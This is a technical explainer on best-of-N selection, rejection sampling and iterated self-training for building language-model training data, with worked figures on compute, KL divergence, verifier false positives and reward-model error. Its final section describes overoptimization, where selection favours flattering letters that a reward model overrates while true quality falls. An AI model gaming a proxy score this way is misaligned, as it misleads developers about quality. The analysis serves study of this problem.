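# Spending inference compute on training responses: best-of-N sampling, tree search and their costs

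## Generating, selecting and training: the parts of the pipeline

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, solve problems and behave as they want. Much of the text for post-training now comes from other language models or from the model being trained. Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe, starts with about a million instruction examples, most of them written by models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

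A developer who trains on model-written responses can accept the first response to each prompt or spend more computation to get a better one. They can sample many responses and keep the best, search among partial responses, or have a model revise its drafts. All of these approaches fit into one pipeline.

### One prompt from start to finish

CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, includes the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. Given this question as a prompt, the generator, the model that writes the responses, might produce four candidates. Each candidate is a complete response, with a few sentences of reasoning followed by an option. The candidates differ because the developer samples with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Lambert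 describes temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 as common and says successful implementations typically use 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

Suppose two candidates end in "grocery cart", one in "fruit basket" and one in "super market". The dataset lists "grocery cart" as the right answer, so the selector can simply compare each candidate's answer with it and keep the two that match. The developer stores these with the prompt, does the same for thousands of other prompts, and trains a student model on the collection. This is called distillation if the student is a different model from the generator, and the generator is called the teacher. When the generator and student are the same model, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) call it self-improvement in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*.

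The training step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the student's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make each token of the kept response more probable given the prompt and the preceding tokens. After training on the grapes example, the student is more likely to reason its way to the cart. The training objective excludes the prompt's tokens because the student needs to answer questions, not write them.

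Rejection sampling keeps every candidate that passes a check, while best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring of N candidates. Usage varies, and Lambert applies "rejection sampling" to the whole procedure, including fine-tuning, and reserves "best-of-N" for answering a user's query. The choice of selection rule changes the training data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored candidates for each. Taking the best candidate per prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall raises the average from 0.76 to 0.78, but the training set then has two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, on which the generator did worst.

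Lambert's companion experiments pair each selection rule with a control that picks candidates at random. If the selected data doesn't train a better student than the random data, the selector, or the pool it chose from, is adding nothing useful. This test is easy to run, and comparing the student before and after training on selected responses can't replace it, because training on unselected responses may also improve the student.

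### Verifiers, reward models and judges

A selector that checks correctness is called a verifier. It may be an answer key, as in the grapes example, a unit test that runs a candidate program, or a proof checker. Verifiers are the most dependable selectors available, but most check only part of the response. An answer key, for example, accepts a candidate that reaches "grocery cart" through nonsensical reasoning. Bansal and colleagues call such a response a false positive. On a question with five options, a blind guess will produce one about a fifth of the time.

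Alignment data, the examples that teach a model how to treat its users and what to refuse, rarely comes with correct answers to check against. If a user wants help with an angry letter to a landlord, many replies would do, and no program can tell which is best, so developers rely on comparisons. A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Here, the chosen letter might firmly ask for the repair, while the rejected one threatens the landlord. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes the usual sequence, in which a fine-tuned model writes both answers, developers train a reward model on the preferences between them, and the reward model then supplies feedback for further training. Other methods train the student directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

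A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The standard version, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ to

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two scores. If the firm letter scores 2 and the threatening one scores 1, the model predicts that people prefer the firm letter about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. This makes picking the top scores across prompts riskier than picking within a prompt: the training comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, and nothing in them fixes how a 0.8 on one prompt relates to a 0.8 on another.

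A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or filter responses against written criteria, for instance "Does the letter state the repair needed, and does it avoid threats?" The developer can change the standard just by rewriting the criteria. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats both judges and reward models as proxies whose validity depends on how developers trained and used them, and notes that judges are known to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position.

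### Two measurements

Coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one of $k$ candidates is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw a larger number $M$ of candidates for a prompt, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random set of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{M-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 candidates for a prompt are correct, a random set of 3 has a 53% chance of including a correct one. Averaging this chance over all prompts gives the coverage for sets of 3. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one model's coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Coverage is the upper limit on how often selection can succeed, because a selector can't keep a correct response that the generator never wrote. Selection reaches that limit only if the selector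 finds a correct candidate whenever one exists.

The other measurement is how far selection moves the output from what the generator would normally write. The KL divergence of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is the average, over responses drawn from $q$, of $\log(q(y)/p(y))$. It is zero when the two are identical. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a generator that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward that favors 1. Keeping the better of two draws gives a 1 with probability 3/4, and the divergence from the generator is about 0.13. With four draws, the probability is 15/16 and the divergence is about 0.46. Developers generally want a high reward at a low divergence, because a model that stays close to its starting point is more likely to keep the abilities it had.

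### Paying once or paying every time

A company can also use these procedures to answer users directly, by drawing sixteen candidates for each query, scoring them, and showing the user the best one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes this use of computation at deployment from its use during training. Training uses the computation once, while deployment repeats it for every query. Drawing sixteen candidates for each of 100,000 training prompts produces 1.6 million responses, and what the student learns from them stays in its weights. Doing the same for a million daily queries requires 16 million responses every day. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of training, because a student that answers once may not match the full procedure that produced its data.

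Hariri and colleagues group the methods for using more compute on a response by where that compute is used. They write about deployment, but the same categories apply equally to generating training data.

In independent sampling, the generator writes many complete candidates, and no information passes between them until all are finished. The method is simple and doesn't abandon any approach partway through. The quality of the final choice then depends on the selector.

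Tree search scores partial responses, drops the weak ones and branches from the promising ones. This saves the compute needed to finish responses that are unlikely to succeed, but it requires scoring unfinished work, and an inaccurate score can make the search drop a response that would have been correct.

Sequential methods use all the extra computation on one response, either by letting the model reason for longer or by having it criticize and rewrite a draft. They need little coordination, but if the response starts with the wrong approach, the model has to detect and correct the mistake itself, because there is no other attempt to use instead.

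Many practical systems combine these methods, most often by searching first and then selecting among the finished responses. The best choice probably depends on the kind of task, according to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), which tests a single attempt, parallel sampling and self-revision at fixed budgets.

To compare methods, researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Generating one token with a model of $P$ parameters takes about $2P$ FLOPs, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A response of $T$ tokens therefore takes about $2PT$. With a 9-billion-parameter model, a 500-token response takes about 9 trillion FLOPs, and sixteen candidates of that length take about 144 trillion.

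The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which also puts training at about $6P$ per token, since the backward pass that computes the parameter updates takes roughly twice the compute of the forward pass. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) makes the same assumption. So if the generator and student are the same size, generating three candidates takes about as much compute as training once on one of them, and at N = 16 most of the compute goes into responses that the developer discards.

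The $2P$ figure omits a term that grows with context length. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this term is small for short contexts but equals $2P$ when the context length is twelve times the model's internal width. For a width of 4,096, that is about 49,000 tokens, which extended reasoning can reach. The figure also doesn't account for differences in hardware, as Bansal and colleagues note about their own use of it.

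### Imitating a slower process

All of these methods use a model to build a slow process, such as sampling and selecting, that gives better answers than the model does alone. The developer then trains the model to give those answers directly, and can repeat the cycle with the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of this, called iterated amplification, for tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. A human expert breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the results. The model then trains on the combined answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the procedure as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a human answering with M's help.

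Christiano and colleagues' proposal closely resembles expert iteration, the approach behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, but it uses no external measure of success such as winning a game. Instead, what counts as a good answer depends on how the human splits questions and combines the replies. This makes the method attractive for alignment data, where no external measure exists.

The paper's experimental support is modest. The experiments used five toy tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The paper acknowledges that these results don't show that people can break down real questions in the same way.

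In early 2025, Ord applied the idea to language models and thought that many repeated rounds might lead to rapid gains, but might also stall early or work only in fields like mathematics and coding. Single rounds are less speculative. For example, Lambert recounts that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, sampled responses from a version late in its training, filtered them, and built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples.

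*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early form of the cycle for reasoning data. It started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and ten worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the rationales that led to the right answer, fine-tuned GPT-J on them, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round's rationales. They restarted from the original GPT-J each time they fine-tuned, to avoid overfitting.

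This loop stops making progress once the model can solve no new questions, because a question it never gets right adds nothing to the training set. For each question the model had failed, the researchers showed it the right answer and asked for a rationale leading there. In their grapes example, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the rationale explains that the answer should be a place where grocery items go before checkout. They then deleted the hint, so that the student trained on the rationale as if the model had found it unaided.

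On CommonsenseQA, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. It scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the same GPT-J model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. On addition problems of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without rationales. STaR used very little sampling. In each round, the model attempted each question once, taking the most probable token at every step, and made one more attempt with the hint if the first failed.

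## What best-of-N selection does to the training data

STaR gave its model one or two attempts at each question. If a developer instead draws sixteen candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the training data improves. The developer can calculate the improvement with basic probability, using only N and the order in which the selector ranks the generator's responses.

### The best-of-N distribution

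A generator asked for a letter to a landlord might write a threatening letter 30% of the time, a vague one 60% of the time and a firm, polite one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the threatening letter lowest and the firm one highest. If these responses are arranged by score along a line from 0 to 1, the threatening letter covers 0 to 0.3, the vague one 0.3 to 0.9 and the firm one 0.9 to 1. Drawing one response is then like picking a random point on the line. Best-of-N picks N random points and keeps the rightmost.

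The rightmost point lies at or below some position $t$ only if all N points do, which has probability $t^N$. The chance that it falls within one response's stretch is therefore the chance that it lies at or below the right end, minus the chance that it lies at or below the left end. For a response $y$, the right end is $F(y)$, the share of the generator's responses that score no higher than $y$. The left end is $F^-(y)$, the share that score strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues use this argument to derive the probability that best-of-N returns $y$:

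$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

With four candidates, selection picks a threatening letter only if all four are threatening, which happens 0.8% of the time. It picks a vague letter 65% of the time ($0.9^4 - 0.3^4$) and a firm one 34%. With sixteen candidates, the share of firm letters rises to 81%, and threatening letters practically disappear.

The formula assumes that no two different responses have the same score. If some do, it gives the combined probability of the tied responses. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave the selected data unchanged.

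*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-N, rewrites the formula as the generator's own probability for $y$ multiplied by a weight. When any exact wording is rare, as it is for a letter of a few hundred words, the weight is close to $N F(y)^{N-1}$. At N = 16, this makes the very best responses sixteen times as common and a response of median quality about 2,000 times rarer. Because the weight can fall almost to zero but never exceed N, best-of-N is much more effective at removing bad responses than at multiplying excellent ones. Only one kept response in 16 comes from the generator's worse half at N = 4, and about one in 65,000 at N = 16.

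### How often the selected response wins

The win rate is the chance that the selected response scores higher than a single new response from the same generator, with a tie counting as half a win. It can be at most N/(N + 1), which best-of-N reaches when no scores tie. In that case, the N candidates and the new response are each equally likely to score highest. The new response therefore scores highest with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N wins the rest of the time.

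Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound, because ties can only reduce the win rate. In the letter example, best-of-4 wins about 72% of the time instead of 80%, since both sides often produce a vague letter. Even with a huge N, best-of-N would win only 95% of the time, because a tenth of single attempts are firm letters too. The bound is nearly exact for long, varied responses. If the generator gives no single response a probability above $\delta$, the win rate falls short of the bound by at most $\delta(N-1)/2$.

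Best-of-N also has its strongest theoretical support when judged by win rate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a well-chosen N it is optimal in both win rate and the number of samples needed. Their result requires a reward model that usually orders pairs of responses correctly, and an N small enough that selection doesn't exploit the reward model's errors. Earlier theory found best-of-N suboptimal when success was measured by the average of a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block argue that such a reward may not exist when all the evidence about quality comes from comparisons.

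### How far the data moves from the generator

The same line gives the KL divergence of the selected responses from the generator's usual output. When every response is rare, the weight on a response at position $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$, and its logarithm is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. (All logarithms here are natural.) For the rightmost of N random points, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$. The divergence is then

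$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami and colleagues show that this expression, which researchers long treated as the exact divergence for any generator, is an upper bound and can far exceed the true value. Their counterexample is the generator used earlier to illustrate KL divergence. It outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward favors 1. Best-of-N returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability $1/2^N$. With four draws, the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. As N increases, best-of-N returns 1 almost every time, and the true divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula keeps growing and gives 3.17 at N = 64.

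The formula fails here because its derivation treats every draw as a new response that might beat all the earlier ones. This generator has only two responses, so once a 1 has turned up, further draws change nothing. In general, the true divergence levels off at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the generator's probability for its highest-scoring response. It may also level off temporarily before reaching that limit. Beirami and colleagues construct a generator with five possible outputs, where the best has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence levels off early and rises again only when N approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear.

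How much the formula overstates the divergence depends on the prompt. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For sixteen candidates and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005, so the formula is nearly exact for a letter or an essay. For "What is the capital of France?", which a model answers in nearly the same way every time, Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap between the formula and the true divergence at about 20 candidates with Gemma 9B, an open Google model. A developer can get a safer estimate by averaging $\log\left[(1-(1-\varepsilon_y)^N)/\varepsilon_y\right]$ over the kept responses, where $\varepsilon_y$ is the probability that the generator assigns to each one. This average is also an upper bound, and it levels off when the true divergence does.

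The correction favors best-of-N. Studies that used the formula when comparing alignment methods on plots of reward against divergence overstated how far best-of-N drifted. In a three-output example with the same probabilities as the three letters, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N came very close to the highest possible win rate at each level of divergence.

The amount of drift from the generator, measured by KL divergence, also limits how much the average reward can rise. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that experiments found reward rising with the square root of the divergence, and that later theory established this as an upper limit. For normally distributed scores, the limit is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations above the generator's average. At N = 16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-N achieves 1.77.

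### Diminishing returns

The table lists these quantities. Its last column assumes normally distributed scores and uses the exact values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page on the largest of N normal draws.

| Candidates per prompt (N) | Win rate against one response, at most | KL divergence from the generator, at most | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average |
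|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 2.34 |

The developer must generate and score all N candidates, so the compute per kept response grows in proportion to N. The first three extra candidates raise the expected score by about 0.34 standard deviations each. The next twelve add about 0.06 each, and the 48 after that about 0.01 each. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on extreme values in normal samples, gives an expected best score of 3.25 standard deviations above the mean for 1,024 candidates. That is 0.9 more than the best of 64 and takes sixteen times the compute.

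The same article gives a formula for how much the best score varies between sets of draws. At N = 16, the standard deviation of the best score is about 0.54, compared with 1 for single responses, so the selected data is more even in quality as well as better on average.

These figures help explain why developers often choose a small N. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world, describes sampling four candidate reasoning traces per query for its training data. According to the table, four candidates give more than half of the score gain that 16 would, for a quarter of the generation compute.

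The assumption of normal scores needs to hold mainly at the upper end of the distribution, because the rest has little effect on the maximum. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) makes this assumption for the upper end and cites earlier work that found it to hold for several pairs of language model and reward model. If high scores are more common than a normal distribution predicts, a large N gains more than the table suggests. If the scale has a ceiling, as with a judge that grades from 1 to 10, the gain stops once the best score reaches it.

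The last column is in standard deviations, so the actual gain depends on how much the generator's responses vary. Suppose one generator's responses average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The first is better if the developer draws one response per prompt. With sixteen, the best response averages 6.8 points for the first generator and 8.0 for the second. Li and colleagues note that ordinary reward-based post-training raises the average score and tends to reduce the variety of responses. A heavily post-trained model may therefore gain less from selection than its average score would suggest, so it helps to measure the spread of scores before choosing a generator.

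### Keeping every response that passes a check

Best-of-N always returns a response, even if all N candidates are bad. Rejection sampling with a yes-or-no check can return none or several. Each response it keeps is a random draw from the generator's passing responses, in their original proportions. Drawing 100 candidates for a prompt instead of ten yields about ten times as many passing responses, but they are no better on average. In best-of-N, however, a larger N changes the kind of response the developer keeps.

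If a share $p$ of the generator's responses to a prompt pass, the kept responses have a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from its usual output, however many responses the developer draws. This is 0.11 for a prompt the generator gets right 90% of the time and 4.6 for one it gets right 1% of the time, so the correct answers to hard questions are the data furthest from what the generator normally writes. The second figure is higher than the bound for best-of-64.

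A numerical score can serve as a yes-or-no check if the developer sets a threshold. Beirami and colleagues analyze a method that keeps drawing responses until one reaches the threshold. It has a higher win rate than best-of-N for the same average compute, but a lower one for the same divergence. If one response in 16 reaches the threshold, the method takes 16 draws on average and beats a single response 97% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16, but its divergence is 2.77, compared with 1.84. Lowering the threshold to bring the divergence down to 1.84 reduces the win rate to 92% and the average number of draws to about six.

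The main question for rejection sampling is how many prompts end up with at least one passing response. If each draw succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ draws fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 16 draws, a prompt with $p = 0.1$ yields at least one correct response 81% of the time, and a prompt with $p = 0.01$ yields one 15% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 29 draws for the first prompt and 299 for the second. As a rule of thumb, a prompt needs about $3/p$ draws for a 95% chance.

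After $k$ draws on a prompt with success rate $p$, one more draw raises the chance of at least one success by $p(1-p)^k$. This benefit is small for easy prompts, which almost certainly have a success already, and for very hard ones, where the next draw will probably fail too. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) defines a problem's hardness so that it roughly equals $1/p$, and proves that the benefit peaks where the hardness equals the number of draws. After 16 draws, the next one adds about 2.2 percentage points for a prompt with a success rate of one in 17, 0.1 points for a rate of one in 1,000, and practically nothing for a rate of one in two.

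Real problem sets contain many prompts that a model almost always solves and many that it almost never solves. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that in repeated attempts at the DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, almost always solved about 40% of them and almost never solved about 18%. If a developer draws the same number of candidates for every prompt, much of the compute goes to producing more correct answers to questions the model can already answer.

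One remedy is to sample in stages. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved, and 100 more at those that remain. Suppose that, of 1,000 problems, 400 have a success rate of 95% per attempt, 420 have 30% and 180 have 1%. The staged procedure uses about 22,000 attempts. Giving every problem 112 attempts would use 112,000 and solve the same number on average, because the extra attempts would only add correct answers to problems that already had one.

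### Coverage of a whole set of prompts

The chance that every draw fails shrinks exponentially with the number of draws for a single prompt, but the unsolved share of a whole set of prompts shrinks much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by the spread of success rates across prompts. If every prompt had a success rate of $p = 0.5$, 16 draws would leave 0.0015% of them unsolved. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would still be 0.5, but the unsolved share after $k$ draws would be $1/(k+1)$, or 5.9% after 16. The share falls slowly because the easy prompts are solved early, and each new draw is less likely to solve the hard ones that remain.

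The researchers checked this on 128 mathematics problems with the Pythia models, a family of small open models. Performance on each individual problem improved exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average over all problems followed a power law, a curve that flattens much sooner. They also proved that the shape of this curve depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. A developer can therefore forecast coverage by fitting a distribution to the success rates from a modest number of attempts and using it to calculate what a larger number would achieve. This method needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute than extending the observed curve to reach the same accuracy.

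Brown and colleagues note that, in theory, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually solve every problem, but their experiments show that even 10,000 attempts per problem can be too few. On the programming problems in CodeContests, that many attempts raised the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, from 0.02% to 7.1%, but none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem. A model with a success rate of even 0.03% on a problem would have had a 95% chance of solving it at least once, so the Pythia models' success rates were almost certainly lower than that on nearly every problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

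The same limit applies to best-of-N. Because the weight on a response can't exceed N, a kind of letter that the generator writes once in 1,000 attempts will make up at most 1.6% of best-of-16 data. A kind that it never writes won't appear, however highly the reward model would have scored it. To get kinds of responses that the generator doesn't produce, a developer has to change the prompt or the generator, or edit the responses.

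### Several small rounds

Applying best-of-N to responses that are already the best of N gives the same distribution as best-of-$N^2$ on the original generator. This follows from the line of responses. After one round, the share of responses that score no higher than $y$ is $F(y)^N$. A second round raises this share to the power N again:

$$\left(F(y)^N\right)^N = F(y)^{N^2}$$

After $T$ rounds of best-of-$N$ selection, the result is best-of-$N^T$. For example, picking the best response from each of four groups of four, and then the best of those four winners, gives the best of all sixteen.

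On its own, this saves no compute, since four groups of four still require sixteen candidates. Training the model between rounds makes the saving possible. If the trained model writes best-of-4 responses on its first attempt, the second round needs only four new candidates per prompt, for a total of eight. Ten rounds of best-of-2 would use 20 candidates per prompt and reach best-of-1,024. Training in each round takes about as much compute as generating three more candidates per prompt, so the ten rounds would use the equivalent of about 50 candidates. Sessa and colleagues favor repeated rounds with a small N for this reason, and because a large N makes the target distribution more sensitive to errors in estimating how a response ranks.

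*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of training on best-of-N data makes the model only as good as best-of-N applied to the starting model, and that going further takes more rounds. The arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that the student reproduces the selected distribution perfectly. Suppose the best kind of response has a probability of one in 1,000. After a first round of best-of-4, it appears in the data for about four prompts in 1,000, and the second round improves on the first only if the student learns something general from those few examples.

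Several small rounds of selection can change a model as much as one large round. Five rounds of best-of-4 together amount to best-of-1,024. Each round has a KL divergence of at most 0.64 from the model before it, but the combined divergence from the original generator is up to 5.93. That is almost twice the sum of the five separate figures, because KL divergences don't simply add up. A developer who runs several rounds should therefore measure drift from the original model and expect the errors of a large N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that an imperfect selector can choose wrong answers more often as N grows.

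If the rounds of selection and training continue indefinitely, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response for each prompt, and the model no longer produces the varied responses that selection relies on. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyzes both this limit and a common safeguard, which mixes the selected distribution with the current model and the original one after every round. With suitable proportions, the process converges to a model that balances a high win rate against closeness to the original.

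Repeating the selection has much less effect when the check is yes-or-no. Once a model gives only passing responses to a prompt, another round of the same check removes nothing. Further rounds can help only with prompts the model still fails, and only if training on the other prompts has made it more likely to pass these.

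## How errors in the selector limit the gain

The gains calculated so far are in the selector's score, and quality improves only as far as the selector is right. A verifier that accepts some wrong responses adds errors to the data at a rate that depends on the prompt, not on the number of candidates. A reward model's errors do more damage as N grows, because each extra candidate is another chance to produce a response that the reward model overrates.

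### Wrong responses that pass the check

Suppose a set of unit tests passes every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If the generator solves a problem 10% of the time, 1,000 candidates include 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. The developer keeps 145 programs, and 69% of them are correct. On a harder problem that the generator solves 1% of the time, 10 correct programs and about 50 wrong ones pass, so only 17% of the kept programs are correct. For a success rate $p$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the correct share is

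$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

| Generator's success rate | Correct share at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 21% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |

When the success rate is about equal to the false-positive rate, roughly half of the kept responses are wrong. Below that point, most are.

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that an imperfect verifier limits accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. More draws do bring more hard prompts into the data. With 16 draws, a prompt with a 1% success rate has a 15% chance of yielding a correct response but a 63% chance of yielding an accepted one, so a developer who counts accepted responses will overestimate coverage on such prompts about fourfold.

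This weakens the case for the staged sampling described earlier, which uses most of its compute on unsolved problems. In the same set of 1,000 problems, the generator solves 180 only 1% of the time. With a 5% false-positive rate and one accepted response kept per problem, about 195 of the kept responses are wrong, and 150 of those come from the 180 hardest problems. The last stage makes 100 more attempts at each remaining problem, about 8,900 in total, and adds about 17 correct responses and 72 wrong ones.

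Stroebl and colleagues measured when such extra attempts stop helping. They drew 200 programs per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and stopped at the first program that passed the original tests. A correct program earned one point, and a program that failed a much larger hidden test suite received a penalty of zero to eight points. When false positives were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the calculation ignored the cost of compute. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

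Using a single false-positive rate for all problems is a simplification, because the rate varies with the generator and the task. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives among weaker models' passing programs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with hidden tests for checking patches. On tasks whose tests had passed an earlier audit, 26% of the distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model were wrong. This share ranged from 19% to 36% across difficulty levels and was not clearly higher on hard tasks.

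The share can stay that level only if wrong patches pass far more often on easy tasks. By the arithmetic above, about 4% of wrong patches would pass on a task where one attempt in eight passes, and about 65% where seven in eight do. This is plausible for software, because a patch can handle the reported case but break a nearby function that no test covers. The 26% is also a low estimate, because Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script then exposed the fault, and they left another 37% undecided.

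### What each kind of error costs the student

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much these errors matter in training. They sampled programs from a 4-billion-parameter model, built training sets of 1,300 programs each for the same problems, and varied only the share that passed all the tests. The student's gain on new problems fell almost linearly with that share, from 7.4 percentage points when every program was correct to 5.4 at 75%, 3.6 at 50% and 1.9 at 25%. If the trend continues, data that is 17% correct would give a gain of about 1.3 points.

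Rejecting correct responses had almost no effect on the student. When the researchers hid three quarters of each problem's correct programs, its score changed by 0.03 points, while admitting a quarter of the false positives lowered it by 1.6. The effect of rejection stays small as long as enough correct responses remain to fill the training set. Drawing four times as many candidates added 1.6 points under a strict check that required programs to pass every test, but had no detectable effect under a looser check that required them to pass half. The student scored higher with eight candidates and the strict check than with 32 and the looser one.

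A developer who has to choose between accepting wrong responses and rejecting correct ones should therefore make the verifier stricter and draw more candidates to compensate. Drawing more candidates doesn't help if the tests reject every reasonable answer. Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the SWE-Gym tasks their model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Some of these tests call a private function that the issue never mentions. In one task, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the number of passing attempts from zero to seven out of eight. It makes sense to read a few unsolved prompts before paying for hundreds more attempts at them.

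Developers can also add tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem on which generated tests cut the false positive rate from 20.3% to 3.0% but lowered the pass rate of solutions labeled correct from 100% to 80.5%. For a generator that succeeds 10% of the time, this would raise the share of kept programs that are correct from 35% to 75%, which is well worth losing about a fifth of the correct ones.

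The evidence on whether verifier errors hurt reinforcement learning, which trains directly on the verifier's verdicts, is mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that test accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training after the developers mixed in problems with weak tests. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote tests that caught a quarter of the false positives in their training set and detected no change in the trained model, possibly because a quarter was too few.

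Another option is to add a second verifier. Two independent checks with a 5% false-positive rate would together pass only 0.25% of wrong responses, and on a prompt with a 1% success rate, the share of passing responses that are correct would rise from 17% to 80%. Independence is difficult to achieve, however, because asking the same judge twice mostly repeats its mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which calculates how to divide a budget between sampling and checking, therefore includes the correlation between repeated verifier calls in its model.

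### When the score rises and quality falls

Random noise in a reward model reduces the gain from best-of-N sampling, but true quality still rises on average with every increase in N. If the score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, best-of-16 raises true quality by an average of 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a noiseless score.

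Rare, badly overrated responses do more harm. Suppose one in 1,000 letters to the landlord opens with lavish flattery, and the reward model scores it above every other letter although its true quality is average. The model scores all the other letters accurately. Flattering letters then make up 1.6% of the selected data at N = 16, 6% at N = 64 and 64% at N = 1,024. The average true quality of the selected letters is 1.74 standard deviations above the generator's average at N = 16 and 2.20 at N = 64, but only 1.17 at N = 1,024. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't notice the drop. This is called overoptimization, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect measure that true quality falls.

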